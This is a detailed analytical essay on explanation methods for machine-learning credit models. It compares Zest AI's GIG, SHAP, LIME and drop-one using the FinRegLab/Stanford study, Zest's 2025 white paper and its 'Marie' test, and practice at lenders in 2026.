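The paper's experiments show that GIG runs on many kinds of models, but provide little evidence that its reasons are more accurate. In the first experiment, Merrill and colleagues returned to the moons data and tested three versions of an added third variable. GIG gave the variable no credit when it was pure noise, all the credit when it was the correct answer, and some when it was a mixture of the two. The test is a useful check for serious errors, but it did not compare GIG with a competing explainer.

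The direct comparison with TreeExplainer used points from two overlapping ovals and a model of 50 trees. GIG's attributions separated more clearly than TreeExplainer's into three groups, one for each oval and one for the overlap. The paper presents this as evidence that GIG captured the structure of the model's scores better. But clear groups don't show that an explainer has divided each score correctly between the two variables.

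The third test used "covertype", a public dataset for predicting the type of forest on a piece of land. Merrill and colleagues explained a tree model, a neural network and several combinations, with and without conversion to percentiles. Conversion moved vertical distance to water from ninth place to fifth in the neural network's ranking, but the top four variables stayed in the same order. If those were principal reasons in a denial notice, a lender that listed four would have given the same ones with or without conversion. The rankings were also for the data as a whole, not for individual cases.

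None of the three tests used credit data. Budzik later applied GIG to a real lending model made from four XGBoost models and two neural networks, and published its 12 most important variables. There is no independent standard to check the list against, so it demonstrates only that GIG can produce a ranking for such a model. The ranking would also need much more work before it could be used in a denial notice. Four of the 12 variables concern bankruptcy. The highest of them ranks fifth, but their combined importance exceeds that of the top variable, the proportion of income sources that are current. However, several income variables could be grouped as well.

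### What later research adds

Academic critics of Shapley attributions have raised some of the same problems without endorsing Zest's solution. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) argued in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that fixing the mathematical problems requires further complexity, such as reasoning about causes. They also doubted that Shapley values suit what people want from an explanation. That doubt extends to GIG, which also divides a score into shares.

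Blair Bilodeau and colleagues raised a more general problem in "Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution" (2024). They proved that, for sufficiently flexible models, attributions that add up to the score difference and combine linearly, including SHAP and IG, can be no better than guessing at some questions about the model's behavior. One such question is whether a small change in a variable would raise or lower the output. GIG has both properties by definition, so the result very probably applies to it too. Such attributions can still be useful for accounting for a score, but the result is a reason not to treat them as advice on how to get approved.

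Correlation between variables is still a concern. In *Explainability in machine learning* (June 2026), Cickovic and Serafino, two Bank of England staff members writing in a personal capacity, tested SHAP, LIME and two other methods on artificial data. Each dataset had 50,000 rows and 50 variables, and the outcome was a simple weighted sum of the variables plus noise. They trained four types of model, ranked the variables with each explainer and compared the rankings with the true weights, repeating this 500 times. Agreement was close to 1, a perfect match, when the variables were independent. When they were correlated, with a typical correlation of only about 0.20, median agreement usually fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and some runs were below zero.

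These results support Zest's warning about correlated data, but they don't isolate the explainers' errors, because Cickovic and Serafino compared the explanations with the process that generated the data, not with what each trained model had learned. If a model uses one variable as a substitute for another, an accurate explainer should report the substitute, and so should an accurate notice. The study did not test GIG. Cickovic and Serafino suggest grouping related variables and examining how a model's output changes under "what if" variations.

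The design of the model may matter more than the choice between SHAP and a gradient method. *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Credit Risk Model Interpretability* (2021) applied SHAP and Integrated Gradients (IG) to neural networks, and SHAP to XGBoost models. Some of the models had monotonic constraints, which prevent the score from improving when a variable gets worse. The unconstrained models produced "nonsensical explanations for consumers" in every case, while the constrained ones gave logical reasons. A nonsensical explanation can still accurately describe how a model reached its decision, and a better explanation method would not make that model's reasons more sensible.

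## 2020 to 2026: regulators, an independent test and Zest's defense of Shapley methods

In October 2020 the CFPB held an online "tech sprint" on improving adverse action notices, and Zest took part with First National Bank of Omaha, WebBank and Citizens Bank. In an article for American Banker, Zest said the sprint had tested an approach based on Shapley values, and it asked the CFPB to encourage the adoption of such methods. On December 18 Zest answered the CFPB's request for information on AI in finance. According to Zest AI's 2025 white paper, the company used that letter to warn of the dangers of drop one.

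The article claimed that most lenders still used drop one or "impute median", which replaces one variable at a time with its median. Zest correctly objected that both methods ignore interactions between variables. It also objected that changing the data moves a lender "from the real world into a hypothetical one", but this counts against Shapley methods too, because they usually fill in unknown variables with values from other people's data.

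The CFPB's 2022 circular did not favor any explainer.

### The FinRegLab and Stanford study

The most direct independent evidence comes from *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023), which updates a 2022 study by Stanford economists and FinRegLab, a nonprofit research center. Seven companies supplied tools: Arthur, Fiddler, H2O.ai, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI. The researchers added open-source versions of LIME and SHAP.

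The data came from a national credit bureau and covered more than 600,000 people who had applied for a credit card in 2011 or 2012. The researchers trained four models to predict default within two years. The two simple models, a logistic regression and a small neural network, used 44 variables, while the two complex ones, an XGBoost model and a larger neural network, used 652. Each tool then had to give four reasons for rejecting each of 3,000 applicants, who counted as rejected because the XGBoost model put their default risk above 10%. Five of the companies completed this task, and four open-source tools brought the total to nine sets of answers.

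Nobody knew the correct reasons, so Blattner and colleagues tested fidelity indirectly:

- **Nearest neighbor test.** They looked for another applicant with almost the same values on the four variables a tool had named. If the model approved that neighbor, something other than those four variables must have mattered in the denial.
- **Perturbation test.** They moved the four variables in a favorable direction and measured how far the predicted risk fell.

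As a benchmark, they ran both tests on four randomly chosen variables. The table gives the averages. Its first row covers the four SHAP tools that listed the variables that most raised the applicant's risk.

| Tools | Complex models: neighbors approved | Complex models: change in risk | Logistic regression: neighbors approved | Logistic regression: change in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, risk-raising variables (4 tools) | 4% | −4 points | 9% | −7 points |
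| LIME (3 tools) | 28% | +1 point | 18% | −12 points |
| Random variables | 33% | 0 | 27% | +1 point |

On the complex models, LIME was barely better than chance. The four SHAP tools also passed a harder test. Changing the variables they identified always lowered the risk more than changing the variables most closely correlated with them. This was true for LIME only 56% of the time.

The comparison was slightly uneven because two of the three LIME tools ranked variables by the size of their effect in either direction. This is a poor way to choose reasons for a denial, since it can pick a variable that helped the applicant. Two SHAP tools outside the leading four ranked variables the same way and also did worse than those four. But the ranking rule can't explain the whole gap. The complex models approved 20% of neighbors for the best LIME tool, compared with 6% for the worst of the leading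 SHAP tools. This test therefore supports Zest's criticism of LIME.

The study provides much less evidence about drop one. It tested permutation importance only on a model's overall behavior and on disparities between racial and ethnic groups, not on individual denials. For overall behavior, permutation tools did well on the logistic regression, but only one of three did well on each complex model, while SHAP tools succeeded in 14 of 16 cases across all three models. On disparities, a group of three tools, two of which left out one variable at a time, beat randomly chosen variables less than half the time. This fits Zest's view, but finding what drives a group disparity is a different task from explaining one person's denial.

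The published results do not show how Zest's tool performed, because Blattner and colleagues replaced the companies' names with codes and changed the codes between sections. Zest says its tool extends SHAP. That description would fit the three company tools in the leading group, but also the company tool that ranked effects in either direction. Zest may not have been among the five companies that submitted reasons.

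The open-source tools did about as well as the companies' tools. That weakens Zest's 2019 case against using SHAP alone, and it gives lenders no evidence that a proprietary extension is worth paying for. However, all four shared models were single models, and Zest designed GIG for mixtures of trees and neural networks.

### How far good tools disagree

Even the four leading SHAP tools often gave the same applicant different reasons. On the logistic regression, pairs of these tools agreed on an average of 2.4 reasons out of four. On the complex models they agreed on 1.8, so switching tools would change, on average, more than half of a rejected applicant's reasons. Pairs of LIME tools agreed on an average of only 0.3.

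Some of this disagreement is superficial, as when one tool names delinquencies over 30 days and another names delinquencies over 60. Blattner and colleagues therefore grouped the variables and counted again. They concluded that much of the disagreement among good tools disappears, but their figures for denials on the complex models support this only for the broadest grouping:

| How the variables were grouped | Reasons shared by two leading SHAP tools, out of 4 |
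|---|---|
| Not grouped | 1.8 |
| By type of information, such as utilization or credit limit | 2.3 |
| By type of loan and type of information | 2.1 |
| By type of loan only | 3.1 |

The last grouping has just four categories, such as "mortgage" and "credit card". A notice giving "credit card" as a reason would probably not be specific enough for Regulation B. At the level of detail used in real notices, two good tools still disagreed on almost half of the reasons. This makes it hard to believe that the mathematics determines a single correct list, though it doesn't show that either list was unlawful, because the regulation accepts more than one method.

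The study also tested Zest's idea, published in American Banker, that reasons tell people how to improve their chances. On the complex models, changing the four named variables was enough for approval in at most 15% of cases. In a separate task, the companies looked for changes that would get each applicant approved within a year. For the XGBoost model, 37% of applicants received suggestions that had nothing in common with the reasons for their denial, so even accurate reasons may be of little use as advice.

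### What Zest says in 2025

Zest AI's white paper says a lender must be able to give the "actual and accurate" reasons for a denial. An explainer should analyze the model itself rather than an approximation of it, account for interactions between variables, and produce results that hold up in an empirical test.

The white paper calls Shapley's mathematical tools "the only defensible way" to explain how machine-learning models make decisions. Zest's researchers had argued in 2019 that Shapley values depend on an arbitrary choice of value function, and that SHAP's algorithm for tree models could explain the wrong number, but the white paper cites Scott Lundberg's work on that algorithm as proof that Shapley methods are sound. It describes Zest's technology as "proprietary extensions" of SHAP that keep the properties that make the explanations valid.

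The change is smaller than it looks, because the white paper uses "Shapley-based" broadly. The term includes Integrated Gradients, which Zest uses for neural networks and which is based on a close relative of the Shapley value. It would probably include GIG too. But GIG and Baseline Shapley can give the same applicant different main reasons, and the claim that only Shapley-based methods are defensible doesn't help a lender choose between them. Zest's extensions are proprietary, so outsiders can't easily check which value function they use.

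Zest's distinction between Shapley methods and LIME is better supported, since SHAP's tree algorithm and Integrated Gradients work with the lender's own model. But in the white paper, Zest also cites the CFPB's remark that explanations "approximate models" as a criticism of methods like LIME. The CFPB made that remark about post-hoc explanations in general in its 2022 circular. A method that uses the real model may still estimate its results from samples, as several versions of SHAP do.

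The white paper also slightly overstates the FinRegLab results. It reports that no approach did better than the best Shapley-based one on simple or complex models. That is true of the nearest neighbor test, but in the perturbation test on the logistic regression, the best LIME tool lowered the predicted risk by 19 points and the best SHAP tool lowered it by 17. LIME's straight-line approximation suits a model that is already close to linear, so this exception doesn't show that LIME works well on machine learning models.

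### The "Marie" test

To show that its reasons are accurate, Zest AI describes a test inspired by the FinRegLab study but adapted to reason codes. Its example is a fictional applicant called Marie, whose main reason for denial is "recent delinquencies". That code is based on three variables, her 5 delinquencies in the last 30 days, 7 in the last 60 and 10 in the last 90. Zest replaces these numbers with those of an approved borrower, here all zeros, and scores her again. Her risk of default falls from 58% to 27%, and recent delinquencies are no longer the main reason. Zest repeats this with other approved borrowers and averages the results. It considers the reason validated if the score consistently improves and the reason consistently drops out of the top five.

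Zest then reports results from a real underwriting model:

| Reason given | Average improvement in score | Average fall in rank |
|---|---|---|
| Credit limit amount | 53% | 16 places |
| Recent delinquencies | 28% | 13 |
| Credit utilization | 24% | 13 |
| Recent inquiries | 20% | 9 |
| Credit history | 19% | 8 |
| Amount past due | 19% | 12 |
| Inquiries | 18% | 10 |
| Collection account payment past due | 15% | 5 |

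All eight reasons moved as Zest expected. The test can catch serious errors, such as a reason code attached to the wrong variables or a reason that barely affects the model's output. Grouping the variables also improves on the FinRegLab study because it matches what applicants read.

But the results are hard to interpret because Zest did not report comparable results for random reasons, LIME or drop one. Approved borrowers have better values on most variables, so replacing almost any group of a denied applicant's values with theirs will probably improve the score. The FinRegLab researchers accounted for this by also testing random variables. Zest also gave only averages, so a lender can't tell how many individual reasons failed. An average fall of five places for collection accounts could easily include applicants for whom that reason stayed in the top five.

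The fall in rank is even weaker evidence, because it largely follows from how Shapley values are calculated. A variable gets a Shapley value of zero when the applicant and the reference have the same value for it, and Zest uses approved applicants as the reference. Giving Marie an approved borrower's delinquencies therefore pushes the attribution for delinquencies toward zero, whether or not the original attribution was good. Drop one would pass this part of the test for the same reason.

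The whole procedure closely resembles drop one. According to the white paper, drop one tests whether a person would have been denied if a variable were missing or "closer to everyone else's". Zest's test does the same with a group of variables, and it can also create the kind of unreal applicant that Zest complained of in 2020. The new Marie has no delinquencies in the last 90 days, but she may still have an amount past due, because that variable belongs to a different code.

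There is nothing wrong with using substitution as a check while rejecting it as a way to rank reasons. The trouble is that the check can't tell a Shapley ranking from a drop-one ranking. In the earlier example with three variables, the applicant's risk rises from 10% to 52%, and delinquencies and utilization interact:

| Reason | Shapley value | Fall in risk when replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Delinquencies | 20 points | 25 points |
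| Short credit history | 12 points | 12 points |
| Utilization | 10 points | 15 points |

If the notice gives two reasons, the Shapley method lists delinquencies and credit history, while the drop-one method lists delinquencies and utilization. Every reason on either list passes Zest's test, because replacing it lowers the risk and removes it from the list.

FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026) describes almost the same test but suggests a stricter version, which also replaces the variables behind lower-ranked reasons to see whether any of them would have improved the score more than the stated ones. In the example, the Shapley list would fail, because replacing utilization lowers the risk by 15 points and replacing credit history lowers it by only 12. The Shapley values are calculated correctly, so the failure shows only that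 they disagree with drop one. FinRegLab acknowledges that the method doesn't provide "perfect ground truth".

### The case for models that need less explaining

Some of Zest's opponents think the search for a better explainer is a mistake. In a 2019 article in Nature Machine Intelligence, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people making high-stakes decisions should use models they can understand directly. She reasoned that an explanation that matched a complex model perfectly would be the model itself, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. She also argued that interpretable models are often about as accurate as complex ones when the data consist of meaningful variables, as credit data do.

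Equifax, a credit bureau that sells its own models, has promoted neural networks with built-in monotonic constraints. Agus Sudjianto and other researchers at Wells Fargo designed networks whose structure is easier to read. In each of these approaches, the developer limits what the model can learn so that the reasons for its decisions are clearer.

Zest AI replies that "interpretable" has no agreed meaning and that nobody works out reasons by looking at an equation. Even a simple credit model has dozens of variables, some of them ratios. A variable with a large weight may matter little if applicants hardly differ on it. Lenders therefore use computers to calculate reasons after scoring, even for simple models. Zest also notes that one of the Wells Fargo papers introduces a separate tool to detect the effects of variables and their interactions.

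This is a fair description of how lenders work, but it overlooks that the later calculation is only subtraction for a scorecard. For a model with interactions, the lender must also choose a rule for dividing their effects among the variables. A model with fewer interactions leaves less to divide. Monotonic constraints help less, since a model can obey them and still contain many interactions.

Zest's other reply is that choosing an interpretable model "almost always" means giving up a significant amount of accuracy, which leads to more defaults or to fewer loans for people who would have repaid. It adds that lenders switching to more accurate models have in many cases approved 40% more Black and Hispanic borrowers without taking on more risk. That figure comes from Zest's own work with lenders, and the white paper doesn't explain how Zest calculated it.

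The FinRegLab study measures the accuracy gap better. It reports each model's AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen person who repaid. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Model | Variables | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Small neural network | 44 | 0.802 |
| Logistic regression | 44 | 0.820 |
| Larger neural network | 652 | 0.860 |
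| XGBoost | 652 | 0.871 |
| Six models built by the companies | 20 to 1,306 where stated | 0.844 to 0.871 |

The gap between logistic regression and XGBoost is large enough to matter to a lender. However, the two models use different numbers of variables, so the gap does not show how much performance is lost by choosing an interpretable model. The small neural network did worse than the logistic regression on the same 44 variables, so a more complex model did not help by itself.

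One of the companies' models was an XGBoost model with monotonic constraints on most variables. Another used only 20 variables and a proprietary design meant to be more transparent. Blattner and colleagues don't say which score belongs to which model, but all six scored at least 0.844. Both models therefore clearly beat the logistic regression and came within 0.027 of the best score. Rudin might not accept either as fully interpretable, and a large lender might still care about a difference of 0.027. But a developer can evidently simplify a model a good deal and still get better accuracy than logistic regression.

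### What lenders do in 2026

FinRegLab developed its April 2026 framework in discussions with banks including Citibank, Fifth Third, JPMorgan Chase and Synchrony. The framework describes the practices of large banks that build their own models, so it may not represent smaller lenders, many of which depend on vendors such as Zest.

These banks have largely come to share Zest's 2018 view of LIME. The framework says lenders should not base notices on a second model that imitates the credit model, and that LIME now serves mainly as a baseline for judging other tools. Lenders increasingly use Shapley values. For XGBoost they often use the interventional version of SHAP's tree algorithm, and for neural networks they tend to use Integrated Gradients. Some have begun to use Owen values, a variant of the Shapley value that treats related variables as a group. Other lenders rely mainly on constraints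 to keep the model itself interpretable.

FinRegLab does not treat any of these methods as the only correct one. It warns that correlated variables can cause problems in some versions of SHAP, as can unrealistic inputs in Integrated Gradients. It mentions that researchers have proposed extensions of Integrated Gradients to tree models, which is why Zest created GIG, but doesn't list these extensions among the methods banks commonly use.

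Lenders also use different reference points. Many override SHAP's default and compare the denied applicant with approved ones, some use all applicants, and some measure how far each factor fell below the highest score the model could give. Grouping related factors can matter as much as the choice of explanation method. In the framework's example, the four largest attributions all concern late credit card payments, so an ungrouped notice would list four versions of one reason. The grouped notice lists late card payments, high utilization, high unsecured balances and a recent bankruptcy.

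A bank that buys its model from a vendor remains responsible for the notices. FinRegLab suggests asking vendors whether and how they validated their method for producing reasons, and what the results were. A bank considering Zest could usefully also ask how randomly chosen reasons and open-source SHAP scored on the same test.
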